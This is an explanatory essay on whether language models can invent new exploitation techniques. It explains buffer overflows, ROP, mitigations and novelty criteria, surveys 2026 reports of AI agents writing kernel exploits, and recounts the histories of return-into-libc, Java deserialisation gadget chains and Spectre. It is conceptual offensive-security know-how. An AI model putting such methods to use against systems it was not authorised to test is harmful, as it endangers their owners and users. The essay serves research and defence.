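# Can AI invent new exploitation techniques, or only apply known ones?

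## What is an exploitation technique, and why might AI be unable to invent one?

An exploit is an input or program that uses a flaw in software or hardware, called a vulnerability, to do something the security rules forbid, such as running an attacker's code on someone else's phone. Most vulnerabilities belong to one product and disappear once its maker ships a fix. An exploitation technique is a method of using flaws to take control of a system, and it works across many vulnerabilities or products, so it remains useful after any one of them is fixed. Attackers and security researchers have developed such techniques over several decades and have described a large share of them in conference talks, academic papers and blog posts.

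Language models trained on that literature can now write working exploits for real software, but how far this can go is disputed. One argument holds that there is a limit, because models recombine published methods and every well-defended target eventually requires one that nobody has published. Judging this argument requires knowing what a technique does, which is easiest to see by following a single flaw.

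### From bug to goal

Suppose a photo viewer reads a picture's width and height from the start of its file, sets aside a block of memory for an image of that size, and copies the pixels into it without checking that they fit. If the file holds more pixels than it declares, the extra ones overwrite whatever lies next to the block. Programmers call this bug a buffer overflow, and by itself it usually just crashes the viewer.

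But the attacker who made the file chose the surplus bytes. With enough trial and error, the attacker can get something useful placed next to the block, such as the address where the viewer will store its next piece of data. If the surplus bytes overwrite that address, the viewer stores the data wherever the attacker chooses. The attacker now has a primitive, which is a single reusable capability, in this case to write a chosen value at a chosen place in memory. A primitive for reading memory is often just as valuable.

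The attacker next takes control of the program. A running program's memory holds its data and also the addresses of instructions it will run later, such as the place to return to when a function finishes. An attacker who can write anywhere in memory can replace one of those addresses and make the processor run different instructions. In the simplest version, familiar since the 1990s, the new address points to instructions hidden in the picture file. The processor runs them with all of the picture viewer's permissions, and the attacker achieves their goal, such as copying the owner's messages.

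A maker who knows about this overflow will fix it. Mitigations are for flaws that nobody has reported yet, and they make a vulnerability harder to exploit without removing it. Non-executable memory, an old and nearly universal mitigation, marks the regions that hold data, including pictures, so that the processor will not run anything stored there. The overflow still lets the attacker write to memory, but this primitive no longer leads to control, because the hidden instructions never run.

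A new technique made the attack possible again. Instead of supplying their own instructions, attackers chained together short fragments of code already inside the program to produce the effect they wanted. The best-known form is return-oriented programming, or ROP. The technique works on almost any program in which an attacker can divert the processor and knows where the code is. That makes it a generic bypass, a technique that defeats a mitigation wherever software makers deploy it.

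Other defences block exploitation at other points. Address randomisation loads a program's code and data at different addresses each time it starts, so an attacker who wants to reuse code does not know where to find it. Attackers usually get around this by reading one address out of memory and working out the others from it. Control-flow integrity (CFI) checks before certain jumps that the original program could legitimately have reached the destination from there. A shadow stack is a second, protected copy of the return addresses. The program stops if the two copies differ, which rules out ordinary ROP.

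Memory tagging acts earlier than any of these. The hardware attaches a small label to each block of memory and to each pointer, or stored address, meant for that block, and access fails if the labels do not match. In the photo viewer, the overflow itself would probably fail this check, before the attacker had gained any primitive. A sandbox acts later, by taking away most of the viewer's permissions. An attacker who controls the viewer completely still cannot open the owner's messages and needs another vulnerability to get out, often one in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Several flaws or primitives used in sequence make an exploit chain. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that what worried them most about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was its ability to turn vulnerabilities into primitives and then combine the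 primitives into complete attacks.

A hardened target is software with several current mitigations switched on, such as a modern browser or kernel. The hardening is rarely complete. A vendor may leave one library without CFI, or load one region of memory at a fixed address. The technique that the mitigation was meant to block still works there, so an attacker doesn't need a new one. Security practitioners often find such deployment gaps, even in flagship products. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) notes that a finding published in 2025 had already defeated the kernel's address randomisation on Google's Pixel phones.

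### The argument in four steps

With these terms in hand, the case for a ceiling runs as follows.

1. Mitigations close known techniques.
2. So each hardened target eventually requires a new technique.
3. Language models only recombine what people have published.
4. So hardened targets stay out of AI's reach unless human inventors supply the technique.

If premises 2 and 3 are both true, the conclusion more or less follows. The argument's weakness is that premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. A mitigation can block a technique in principle but leave it usable in the one library that shipped without the protection. Attackers can also combine old techniques in an order that no mitigation was designed to stop.

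Experiments can test premise 1 fairly directly by giving models the same vulnerabilities with defences on and off. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) did this with 898 cases drawn from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Models still exploited some of them with widely used defences enabled, so a defence can evidently close a technique only partly.

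The useful evidence on premise 2 is how many of the real attacks on browsers, phones and kernels that investigators have analyzed needed a method that was new at the time. The word "eventually" in that premise matters, because a target that requires a new technique only once in ten years gets little protection from that requirement in the other nine.

Shehada and Qian gave agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the public fixes for Linux flaws, then asked them to attack Android kernels that still lacked those fixes. The agents started from an ordinary app, with the production defences on and no web search. They triggered 38 of the flaws and turned 17 into exploits that gave full control of the system, each confirmed by an automatic test on a fresh machine. The exploits relied mostly on established techniques. Attempts to exploit the other 21 flaws failed, 16 because the agent hit its $1,250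 spending limit and five because it concluded that no path existed. An agent that ran out of money may also have lacked a necessary idea, so the failures do not refute premise 2. The successes do show that mostly old methods can defeat a respectable set of defences.

A single clear case of a model producing a technique that nobody had described before would refute premise 3. Such a case is hard to recognise, partly because "recombine" can be read very broadly. ROP grew out of an earlier trick of jumping into a program's existing library functions, and if that counts as recombining, most human inventors would be disqualified too. "Published" is also a difficult test to apply, because professionals keep many methods to themselves.

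Even if AI cannot invent exploitation techniques, it can still use the ones people invent. Once someone publishes a technique, every model with access to the write-up can apply it to every target where it works. The protection gained from AI's inability to invent techniques therefore depends on how often people publish new ones and how quickly models start using them.

### Who believes it

On March 26, 2026, the FreeBSD project, which maintains a free operating system, announced a flaw in its kernel and credited Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, "using Claude", with finding it. Three days later, the security firm Calif asked Claude to write an exploit from the advisory. According to Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026), Claude produced two exploits, each using a different strategy, in about eight hours, and spent roughly four of those hours working. Both gave a remote attacker full control of the machine.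 Calif said this was, to its knowledge, the first remote kernel exploit that an AI had both discovered and written.

One commenter on Calif's post objected that the target had no address randomisation and no check for overwritten return addresses, so the feat amounted to 1990s exploit development. He used AI himself for reverse engineering, maintaining exploits and finding variants of known flaws, but he called the idea that it would soon produce complete attacks on iPhones or Chrome without a human researcher "snake oil". Another comment told the firm to wait until it had beaten a system with hardening from this century. A reply, apparently from Calif, advised the critic to check back as more disclosures came out.

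The complaint about the target is largely fair. *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell* (Ryan A., 2026) reproduces the exploit's banner, which lists a stack overflow followed by ROP. ROP gets around a defence that the simplest attacks of the 1990s never met, but it is a textbook technique. Calif's later research includes an AI audit in May that found 15 more FreeBSD kernel bugs and an August post on three further remote kernel exploits. This work still targets FreeBSD, so it does little to answer a critic who had asked about iPhones and Chrome. The firm's later exploit for Apple's M5 chip comes much closer.

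Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* makes a more polished case for scepticism. It grants that the best models find vulnerabilities and assemble exploit chains on their own, but holds that what they try "traces the shape of what they were trained on". It argues that a hundred runs of one model produce variations of one kind, whereas thousands of independent people have starting points that no model shares. The article presents the view of a bug-bounty platform, a business that pays outside researchers to report flaws, and cites the platform's payouts as evidence: more than $47 million in half a year, up over 25 percent. Because those payouts reward finding flaws, they are very weak evidence about who invents techniques.

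The most careful version of the argument comes from an unnamed researcher whose view Thomas and Erin Ptacek report, and disagree with, in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, published on March 30, 2026. The Ptaceks predict that agents will soon do most of the work of finding and exploiting flaws. The researcher, whom they call the smartest vulnerability researcher they know, accepted that agents would produce working exploits for practically everything, but attributed this to settled science and variations on documented themes. The researcher added that much technique has never been written down, and that nobody yet knows whether models can arrive at it. This claim is narrower than premise 3 and easier to defend. It also suggests a test, because a model that reached an unwritten technique by itself would have done the same work as an inventor, even if a professional had already found the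 technique.

The Ptaceks concede that this leaves room for people at the very top of the craft, but they think the room is small. They estimate that researchers have spent 20 percent of their time on computer science and 80 percent on jigsaw puzzles, such as learning how a font library arranges its memory because that happens to help exploit a browser. They write that most exploit development "isn't new science". In *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*, the security blogger Jericho (2026) agreed with Thomas Ptacek on this and complained mainly about what he had left out.

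Mathias Payer, who studies software security at EPFL in Lausanne, writes in *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* that agents have learned from countless competition write-ups, research papers and talks, and that they make "tedious mitigations useless". A tedious mitigation adds laborious steps to an attack without making it impossible, which worked for years because skilled people are few and get tired. An agent can start from a crash and keep improving the exploit, checking each attempt against the running program, until it gets past the defence. Payer takes no position on whether models can invent anything, and his view of where their skill comes from fits premise 3 quite well. But his argument weakens premise 1, because a defence that relied on tedium never closed the technique and only made it more laborious to use.

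Sean Heelan, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, goes further and in effect makes premise 3 irrelevant. He set agents to attack a small JavaScript interpreter behind modern defences, and reported that their exploits used known weaknesses and deployment gaps, with no new generic break of any mitigation. He points out that human exploit developers don't typically come up with a new break for each exploit either. On his account, an attacker needs a verifier, which automatically tests whether the exploit achieved its goal, and an agent that can search for a solution. With both, output is limited by how much computing a group can pay for rather than by how many hackers it employs. Heelan adds that his interpreter is at least ten times simpler than the ones in Chrome and Firefox, and that nobody can be sure the result carries over until someone spends the money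 to find out.

Others deny that people still have the edge. Tsuji, who heads the Japanese firm Ikotas Labs, told a 2026 conference that AI now matches the world's best hackers and that most humans, himself included, already lose to it. @IT's *「CTFはAIによって終わりました」 現役ハッカーが見た「人間の敗北」* (2026) reports the talk and cautions that he did not mean every situation; its examples of AI beating people come from hacking competitions. In one of his stories, a famous hacker tried every advanced method he knew on a problem and failed, while a newcomer solved it by setting 30 agents on it but could not explain why the answer worked. Organisers design competition problems to have a solution, so the story is better evidence that brute-force search works than that AI can invent techniques.

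The newest and most direct challenge to premise 3 came in mid-October 2026, when OpenAI ran an unreleased model against the Linux kernel and obtained exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, each of which gave an ordinary user full control. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that in a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI's staff found 10 techniques they had never seen, and that outside specialists in kernel exploitation did not recognise them either. OpenAI withheld the details for safety reasons, which is defensible but means that nobody else can check. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* likened the report to guerrilla marketing but said the results deserve attention.

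Shehada and Qian, by contrast, do describe what they found. They count two new strategies, meaning overall routes to control, among their 17 Android exploits, and three new techniques for handling memory or timing along the way. The agents' inventiveness was uneven. Two agents working on different flaws both needed to keep data they chose in kernel memory long enough to use it, and each found a different trick. The researchers judged that one of the tricks would have worked better in both exploits, but the other agent never found it. They assessed novelty by comparing the exploits with published work, so some professional may have been using the same tricks secretly for years.

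## What makes a technique new?

OpenAI has reported new techniques, and so have Shehada and Qian. How impressive these techniques are depends on what each group counts as new. People use the word for an attack on a recent bug and also for an idea that forces a whole industry to redesign its products. AI can plainly invent the first kind of technique, but whether it can invent the second is still arguable.

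### Five levels of novelty

The photo viewer with the buffer overflow can illustrate five levels, ordered by how much of the discovery still works on another product, or on the same one after its maker fixes the overflow.

1. A new exploit for a new bug. Someone finds the overflow on Monday, and on Tuesday an attacker uses textbook methods to turn it into control of the viewer. Nobody has written this exploit before because nobody knew about the bug.
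2. A new chain of known parts. The viewer runs in a sandbox, so the attacker adds a documented way of reading addresses out of memory and a kernel flaw that is already public. Every part has a write-up somewhere, but nobody has used them together in this order.
3. A new use of a deployment gap. The maker protects the viewer with control-flow integrity, but the attacker notices that the library for one old picture format shipped without it. An old technique works there until the maker rebuilds the library.
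4. A generic bypass of a mitigation. The attacker finds a way past control-flow integrity itself, which works even where every library has it. The same method would work in a music player or a PDF reader, and fixing the overflow does nothing to stop it.
5. A new class of attack. The viewer has no memory errors at all, and the attacker still learns what is in the owner's pictures, for instance by timing how long the processor takes over them. Until someone thinks of this, nobody has built a mitigation against it.

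At the first level, "AI cannot invent" is false almost by definition, because any working exploit for a previously unexploited flaw is new. Claude's FreeBSD exploits meet that standard. Shehada and Qian's agents built new chains mostly from established techniques, and Heelan's agents used deployment gaps. The claim that AI cannot invent therefore has to be about generic bypasses and new classes of attack. Even then, it implies a ceiling on what AI can exploit only if hardened targets require one of those, rather than a new chain or an overlooked library.

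Much of an exploit developer's craft falls between a deployment gap and a generic bypass. The tricks that Shehada and Qian's agents found for holding data in kernel memory are an example. Such a trick is a technique because it can help with many different bugs, but it doesn't defeat any mitigation, so people may disagree about whether it counts as an invention.

### What bounty programmes and prizes count as new

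Some institutions have had to define what counts as a new technique because they give money or prizes for them. Microsoft's definition is the strictest. Its Mitigation Bypass Bounty, launched in June 2013, offered up to $100,000. Microsoft's *Mitigation Bypass and Bounty for Defense Terms* list seven criteria. A method must be generic, be reliable and have reasonable requirements. It must apply to high-risk software such as browsers, work against ordinary applications, and work on the latest version of Microsoft's products. It must also be novel, meaning "not known to Microsoft" and not described in earlier work. The exploit may also use known methods, but the new one must be essential to it.

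The programme excludes return-oriented programming, because Microsoft does not accept the reuse of code already in a program as a bypass of non-executable memory. Entrants must assume that the target has every supported mitigation switched on, even if it ships without some of them. In January 2018 Microsoft also excluded attacks that relied on code that lacked checks from Control Flow Guard, its version of control-flow integrity, so a deployment gap like the one in the photo viewer earns no reward. Five months later it removed Control Flow Guard from the programme altogether, and acknowledged that it had struggled to give researchers clear guidance on what was in scope (Microsoft, 2018).

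Microsoft offers $50,000 to $100,000 for a fundamental advance that universally bypasses current mitigations, $20,000 to $45,000 for a break in the design of certain mitigations, and $5,000 to $15,000 for a mistake in how it implemented one.

Microsoft's *New Bounty Program Details* (2013) gives JIT spraying, which Dionysus Blazakis described publicly in 2010, as an example of a technique that could have qualified. Browsers contain just-in-time (JIT) compilers, which translate a web page's code into machine instructions while the page is running. In JIT spraying, the attacker writes page code whose translation forms different instructions if the processor starts reading it at the wrong point. The compiler then produces the attacker's instructions and places them in memory that the processor is allowed to execute. This gets around non-executable memory and address randomisation, and attackers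 can use it to exploit many kinds of memory bug.

James Forshaw, a researcher at Context Information Security, won Microsoft's first $100,000 bounty in October 2013. Microsoft's *Congratulations to James Forshaw Recipient of Our First $100,000 Bounty* (2013) explains that the company pays far more for a technique than for a single bug because knowing the technique lets it defend against a whole class of attacks. It adds that Thomas Garnier, a Microsoft engineer, had already found a variant of Forshaw's technique, but the company still paid Forshaw in full, citing the quality of his submission and the further variants he had outlined.

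A month later, in Microsoft's *Bounty Evolution* (2013), Katie Moussouris estimated that only "a handful of individuals" could invent such techniques on their own. If invention requires that ability, nearly every professional exploit developer lacks it too. By June 2018 Microsoft had awarded more than $1 million through the programme.

The published terms date from October 2018, and Microsoft still invited entries in its 2026 guidance. But a technique no longer earns the company's largest prize. Microsoft now advertises up to $250,000 for flaws in software that runs on customers' own machines. In its 2024 list, it offered that amount only for serious flaws in Hyper-V, its software for running virtual machines.

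Google has set a lower bar for novelty. It pays researchers to break into Linux kernels that it runs for this purpose, and in 2021 it offered $31,337 for exploiting a patched vulnerability and $50,337 for using either an unpatched one or a new technique (Vela, 2021, *Trick & Treat! Paying Leets and Sweets for Linux Kernel privescs*). In February 2022, it introduced a separate $20,000 bonus for novel techniques (Google, 2022). Examples of what would qualify included bypassing a common mitigation and finding a previously unknown kernel object (a data structure that the kernel keeps in memory) that turns a weak primitive into a strong one. The memory tricks of Shehada and Qian's agents are plausible candidates by this standard, although they would not have met Microsoft's.

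The programme became kernelCTF in 2023, with a maximum reward of $133,337 per submission (Google, 2023). Under the rules, entrants must explain why their technique is novel, and Google decides at its discretion whether it is. They can demonstrate the technique on a bug that others have already exploited, so Google is paying for the technique, not the bug.

Large payments do not require a new technique. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that Nebula Security had earned $92,337 from Google's kernelCTF programme for exploiting a flaw known as GhostLock. That sum exactly equals the programme's listed base reward, three bonuses for reliability and the choice of bug, and the top payment for a second target, so it probably includes nothing for novelty. In its separate programme for Chrome, Google offers up to $250,000 for a full exploit chain and, according to SecurityWeek, a bonus of the same size for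 bypassing MiraclePtr, a single Chrome defence against the misuse of memory that the browser has already released.

Web security has an annual list of top hacking techniques instead of a bounty. PortSwigger's *Top 10 Web Hacking Techniques* recounts that Jeremiah Grossman and Matt Johansen ran the list until 2015, and that PortSwigger, a security company, took it over in 2017. In *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2025*, James Kettle called for nominations of novel, practical techniques that people can reuse on different systems. He contrasted Log4Shell, a famous vulnerability in one piece of software, with the underlying technique, which attackers can use elsewhere. Refinements of known attacks are also eligible.

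The community nominated 63 pieces of research for 2025, a vote cut them to 15, and a panel of five ranked the top ten, partly by expected longevity. Vladislav Korchagin won first place for new ways of attacking web templates, the files a server fills in to produce pages. Kettle praised him for adapting techniques from SQL injection, a long-established attack on databases. The judges evidently did not penalize him for recombining published ideas.

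### Recombining is not the lowest form of invention

The premise that language models only recombine what people have published assumes that recombining cannot take anyone very far, and Korchagin's win counts against that assumption. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity that help to show where it goes wrong. Combinational creativity means putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as in a poetic image. Exploratory creativity means searching a space of possibilities whose rules people already accept, as a composer does when writing a new piece in an established style. Transformational creativity means changing one of the rules, so that ideas the old rules excluded become possible. A standard example is non-Euclidean geometry, which mathematicians reached by giving up Euclid's assumption about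 parallel lines.

Combination, exploration and transformation all occur in exploitation. An exploit chain made of documented parts is a combination. Searching thousands of kernel objects for one that strengthens a primitive is exploration, because the attacker already knows what sort of object would help. Checking every library for a missing mitigation is exploration too. Transformation is rarer. Exploit developers once assumed that attackers had to supply the instructions they wanted to run, and return-oriented programming overturned that assumption.

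These kinds of creativity do not correspond to the five levels, though. JIT spraying is a generic bypass, which is the fourth level, but it combined the compilers already in browsers with heap spraying, an older trick of filling memory with copies of the attacker's data. So even if models can only recombine, they might still find generic bypasses. Anyone arguing for a ceiling would have to show that models cannot transform the rules and that hardened targets eventually require someone to do so.

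Hindsight makes this reply look stronger than it is. The ingredients of JIT spraying seemed obvious once Blazakis had explained it, but he had to pick them out from the many other things he knew about browsers. A model might be able to recite every ingredient of the next generic bypass and still never combine the right ones. That is a reasonable doubt about how well models choose ingredients, and experiments can address it, but it doesn't show that there is a limit to what recombination can produce.

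Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them, which she called psychologically creative, from ideas that nobody has had before, which she called historically creative. Going by Microsoft's account, Forshaw and Garnier each worked out the same class of technique independently, so both were psychologically creative, although at most one of them can have been first. Psychological novelty matters most for judging what a model can do. Defenders care more about whether they have a defence ready, because even a technique that several intelligence agencies already know can catch a vendor unprepared.

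### Where techniques come from

An influential theory of exploitation locates the source of techniques in the target itself. In *Exploit Programming* (2011), Sergey Bratus, Michael Locasto and colleagues describe an exploit as a program and the target as the computer that runs it. The attacker's crafted input is the code. It runs on what they call a weird machine, which the target's designers never intended to build and which results from how their software behaves when something goes wrong. If this is right, a model could draw on the target as well as on the published techniques it was trained on.

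Thomas Dullien, a researcher also known as Halvar Flake, made the idea precise in *Weird Machines, Exploitability, and Provable Unexploitability* (2017). He starts with the machine the designers had in mind. The photo viewer, for instance, should only ever be waiting for a file, reading one or displaying one. But it runs on a general-purpose computer, whose memory can hold far more arrangements of data than the viewer needs. Most of these arrangements correspond to nothing the designers intended, and Dullien calls those weird states.

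A bug such as the overflow lets an attacker push the viewer into a weird state, where its ordinary code keeps running on data it was never meant to handle. The routine that stores the next piece of picture data now writes to an address the attacker chooses, so the attacker can use it as an instruction meaning "write this value there". Other routines become other instructions. Exploiting the viewer means finding a sequence of inputs that uses these instructions to break one of the viewer's security rules.

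On this account, the target's own code already supplies the instructions of a weird machine. An inventor discovers them and works out what they can do together. The account also suggests why some discoveries become techniques. Many programs share compilers, memory managers and conventions for calling functions, so their weird machines have many instructions in common. A method that relies only on the shared instructions will work in all of those programs. A mitigation removes some instructions or makes them unreliable, but usually leaves others.

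This weakens the inference from "models learned from published techniques" to "models can only use published techniques". An agent that has a copy of the target and can run experiments on it has the same raw material as a human inventor. The agent may still find nothing, because the number of possible input sequences is enormous and nearly all of them only crash the program. People have so far found new techniques through insight and a lot of patience.

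Dullien also proved that some weird machines are useless to the attacker. He compared versions of a small program that stores secrets and showed that one design stays secure even if an attacker can corrupt its memory once. Software like that would limit both AI and human attackers. His theory deals mainly with memory corruption and leaves out side channels, such as the timing attack in the fifth level, so it explains little about how people come up with entirely new classes of attack.

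### What a judge cannot know

To tell whether a technique is historically new, we would have to know what everyone else has already done, and attackers have good reasons to keep their techniques secret. In her 2013 post for Microsoft, Moussouris noted that black-market buyers pay more for exclusive exploits that stay useful longer. Her post extended the $100,000 bounty to techniques that investigators found in live attacks, which only makes sense if attackers sometimes use techniques that Microsoft has never seen.

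Defenders keep secrets too. Microsoft kept Garnier's variant secret until it congratulated Forshaw, and then withheld the details until it had a fix. For its current programmes, Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* require entrants to accept that the company may already hold similar or identical material, to keep their submissions confidential until Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and to hold back details that would help attackers for another 30 days. So the published record is always missing some of the newest techniques. Dullien made a related complaint that practitioners in his own field share many concepts they rarely write down.

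When a judge searches the literature and finds nothing, this shows only that the technique is not in the places where the judge looked. For a human inventor, an overlooked source mostly affects who gets the credit. But a language model may have read that source in training, in which case it may not have invented anything. Its training data might include a deleted blog post, a forum thread in Chinese, or one of the published write-ups in which kernelCTF asks its entrants to explain what is novel about their techniques. A developer could search its own training data for such a source, but outsiders usually can't.

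The two claims of novelty from 2026 have different weaknesses. Shehada and Qian compared the techniques they describe with published work, which could not cover private knowledge, but anyone who recognises one of the techniques can say so. OpenAI consulted outside specialists who know of unpublished work, so their failure to recognise a technique is stronger evidence of novelty than a literature search that finds no match. But few other people have seen those techniques, and a specialist bound by an employer's secrecy may not be free to admit having seen one before.

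A cleaner test would ask an agent without web access to bypass a mitigation introduced after its training data ended. The agent could not have read about a bypass unless the designers had published their plans early and someone had already found a flaw in them. It might still have read how people bypassed an older defence of the same kind, and the judge would then have to decide how much of the agent's technique had already been published.

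## When has one new technique opened a whole class of targets?

Whether AI can invent exploitation techniques matters more if a single new technique can expose many targets. A few have exposed hundreds of products at once, and their inventors usually left a good record of where the idea came from. The four examples below come from memory corruption, Java business software, processors and the Linux kernel. A fifth, the iPhone exploit FORCEDENTRY, was at least as original, but its central idea worked on only one target.

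### Reusing a program's own code

A programmer known as Solar Designer wrote an early form of non-executable memory for Linux. His patch stopped the processor from running code on the stack, the region of memory where most buffer overflows happened. In June 1997, he told Linux kernel developers that attackers could get around the patch, probably best by a method called return-into-libc (Solar Designer, 1997, *Non-executable stack patch*).

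Nearly every Unix program loads libc, the standard C library, which includes a function that runs whatever command it receives. An attacker who can overwrite a return address can point it at that function, so the processor never has to run code the attacker wrote.

Two months later, Solar Designer (1997), in *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)*, published a working exploit and a defence against it. He noted that people had been discussing the method on the kernel mailing list for months. His improved patch loaded libraries at addresses containing a zero byte. C programs treat a zero byte as the end of the text, so an overflow that copies text usually stops there, before the attacker has given the function its command.

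The improvement held for about five months, until January 1998, when Rafal Wojtczuk posted *Defeating Solar Designer's Non-executable Stack Patch*, which described two generic bypasses. Solar Designer agreed that attackers could bypass the patch but still recommended it, because the new exploits took longer to adapt to each system. Payer would call this a tedious mitigation. *Defeating Solaris/SPARC Non-Executable Stack Protection* (McDonald, 1999) then adapted the method to a different operating system and processor.

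The next obstacle arose partly by accident. AMD's new 64-bit processors could enforce non-executable memory in hardware, which attackers already knew how to get around. But Linux programs on these processors also passed a function its inputs in registers, small storage slots inside the processor, whereas return-into-libc relied on putting them on the stack. Krahmer solved this in *x86-64 buffer overflow exploits and the borrowed code chunks exploitation technique* (2005) by chaining short fragments of the program's existing code, which moved his data into the right registers before the program called the library function. He demonstrated the method on a small server he wrote for the purpose.

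*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) showed that attackers could build loops and decisions out of existing code, and that removing dangerous functions from libc would not help. Shacham's attack called no functions and used only fragments two or three instructions long, each ending in the instruction that normally returns from a function. Many defenders still thought that code reuse was weaker than injecting instructions because, as Shacham explains, they believed an attacker could only call one function after another and would be limited further if dangerous functions were removed.

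Shacham found many of these fragments because instructions on Intel's x86 processors vary in length. He compares x86 code to English printed without spaces, where a reader who starts at the wrong letter can find "dress" inside "address". A processor that starts at the wrong byte can likewise run instructions that no programmer wrote. His search tool found thousands of usable fragments in one version of libc, and he combined some of them into "gadgets" that each did one small job, such as adding two numbers or choosing between two paths.

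Shacham's set of gadgets was Turing-complete, which means it could express any computation that an ordinary programming language can, given enough memory and time. Turing-completeness does not help an attacker get into a program or grant any permissions that the program lacks.

In practice, most attackers didn't need Turing-completeness. McDonald had already shown that a short piece of code reuse could ask the operating system to make some memory executable, so that the attacker could run ordinary injected instructions. *Return-Oriented Programming*, the full account by Roemer, Buchanan, Shacham and colleagues, says that Turing-completeness matters in practice only on systems where nobody can change memory permissions this way, such as a Sequoia voting machine and the iPhone. For all other systems, it credits code reuse to Solar Designer, McDonald, Krahmer and three other forerunners.

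The idea reached industry quickly, through a 2008 talk at the Black Hat conference on work by Shacham, Buchanan, Roemer and Savage (2008). Within four years of Shacham's paper, researchers had adapted the technique to at least five more kinds of processor, partly automated gadget construction, and used the technique against the iPhone. By 2010, three years after Shacham's paper and 13 years after return-into-libc, a commercial debugging tool supported it and criminals were using it in malicious PDF files aimed at Adobe Reader. Most attackers had no reason to use either return-into-libc or Shacham's technique until Windows and other major systems adopted non-executable memory in the mid-2000s.

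The defence took longer still. Some early proposals relied on detecting suspicious use of return instructions, and in 2010 researchers beat them with a version of the attack that used none. Control-flow integrity, which Roemer and colleagues recommended, dates from 2005, two years before Shacham's paper. But Microsoft began shipping a coarse version in Windows only in late 2014, and Intel released its first processors with a shadow stack in 2020.

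### Java objects that run commands

Java programs often convert an object, such as a customer's shopping basket, into bytes so that they can store it or send it to another program. This is called serialisation, and rebuilding the object is called deserialisation. Some objects run code of their own as Java rebuilds them, for instance to restore a sorted list. By 2015 specialists knew this could be dangerous if the bytes came from an attacker, but they had found and fixed problems one library at a time.

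In January 2015, Chris Frohoff and Gabriel Lawrence gave a talk called "Marshalling Pickles" and released an accompanying tool, ysoserial. They showed how to nest ordinary objects from Apache Commons Collections, a very popular Java library, so that rebuilding the outermost object set off a series of calls, known as a gadget chain, that ended by running a command the attacker chose. All the code in the chain is legitimate and already on the victim's machine, and the attacker supplies only data. The targeted program doesn't have to use the library, as long as Java can load it.

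Java's strict type checking doesn't prevent the attack, because a program that expects a shopping basket rejects any other object only after Java has rebuilt it and the chain has run. Eckenfels and Gregory, who helped maintain the library, explained this in Apache's official response. They added that the discoverers had not thought it necessary to alert the library's team, because the real fault lay in programs that trusted serialised data and removing one chain would only start a "Whack-a-Mole game".

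Very little happened for nine months. In late October, Matthias Kaiser presented attacks based on the technique. On November 6, Stephen Breen of FoxGlove Security, posting as @breenmachine (2015), published *What Do WebLogic, WebSphere, JBoss, Jenkins, OpenNMS, and Your Application Have in Common?*, which included exploits for the latest versions of all five products named in the title. The exploits did not need a password, and large companies run their internal systems on software like this. Oracle issued emergency instructions for WebLogic the following Tuesday, according to CIO's *Thousands of Java applications vulnerable to nine-month-old remote code execution exploit*.

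*Deserialize My Shorts* (Frohoff, 2016) includes a timeline of about 20 products and projects found to be vulnerable, or probably vulnerable, between October 27 and December 30, including software from Cisco, VMware, Symantec and McAfee. Frohoff also describes a colleague at Qualcomm who wrote a script to send the tool's ready-made chains to services on the company's internal network. The colleague found undisclosed vulnerabilities in six products this way, without having to invent or even understand a chain.

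Criminals then used the technique too. In 2016 an attacker exploited a Java deserialisation flaw to take control of 2,000 computers at San Francisco's transit agency, according to *An In-depth Study of Java Deserialization Remote-Code Execution Exploits and Vulnerabilities* (Sayar, Bartel and colleagues, 2022). The study also examined 19 public exploits and found that library maintainers took almost six years on average to remove the gadgets involved. Developers can add new gadgets without noticing, sometimes just by making a class public so that other code can use it.

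As defenders blocked known gadget chains, new ones kept appearing. *Improving Java Deserialization Gadget Chain Mining via Overriding-Guided Object Generation* (2023) collected 86 public chains, 52 of which were not in Frohoff's tool. A better defence is to refuse serialised objects from untrusted sources, or to accept only a short list of harmless types. Oracle added filters for this to Java in 2017, but developers have to set them up, and a program designed to accept arbitrary objects may need another way to exchange data.

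### Spectre and the processor's wrong guesses

Both of these techniques require a mistake in the software, but Spectre, which researchers disclosed on January 3, 2018, can steal data from a program without one.

Suppose the photo viewer from earlier has no overflow, because it checks that every position lies inside the picture before reading a pixel. Checking takes time, so a modern processor guesses the result and carries on. If it guesses wrong, it discards what it computed and restarts from the right place. Processor designers have relied on this technique, called speculative execution, since the 1990s because the guesses are nearly always right. They assumed that a discarded computation had no effect on security.

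But the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. An attacker can give the viewer valid positions until the processor predicts that the next one will also be valid, and then give it one outside the picture. Before the processor discards the resulting work, it reads a secret and fetches data that depends on the secret's value. That data stays in the cache, so the attacker can time later reads to work out which data was fetched and learn something about the secret.

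*Spectre Attacks: Exploiting Speculative Execution*, by Paul Kocher, Jann Horn and colleagues, demonstrated the idea on Intel, AMD and ARM processors, which are in billions of devices. It also showed that JavaScript on a web page could read the browser's memory. Horn, who worked at Google, and Kocher had found the problem independently, and Horn had told the chip makers seven months before the disclosure. In July 2017, a third researcher, Anders Fogh, published a blog post about his failed attempt to read protected memory through speculative execution. His attempt was on the right track, and he became a co-author of the paper.

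Variants of Spectre appeared within months, because processors make many kinds of guess. Horn and a Microsoft researcher found one that exploits guesses about whether two memory operations involve the same address. Others exploit guesses about where a function will return. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Claudio Canella, Jo Van Bulck and colleagues, 2019) arranges Spectre, its relative Meltdown and their variants in a tree according to how each one works. The researchers tested gaps in the tree and found six attacks that nobody had investigated. Knowing how Spectre worked allowed them to search for further attacks fairly systematically.

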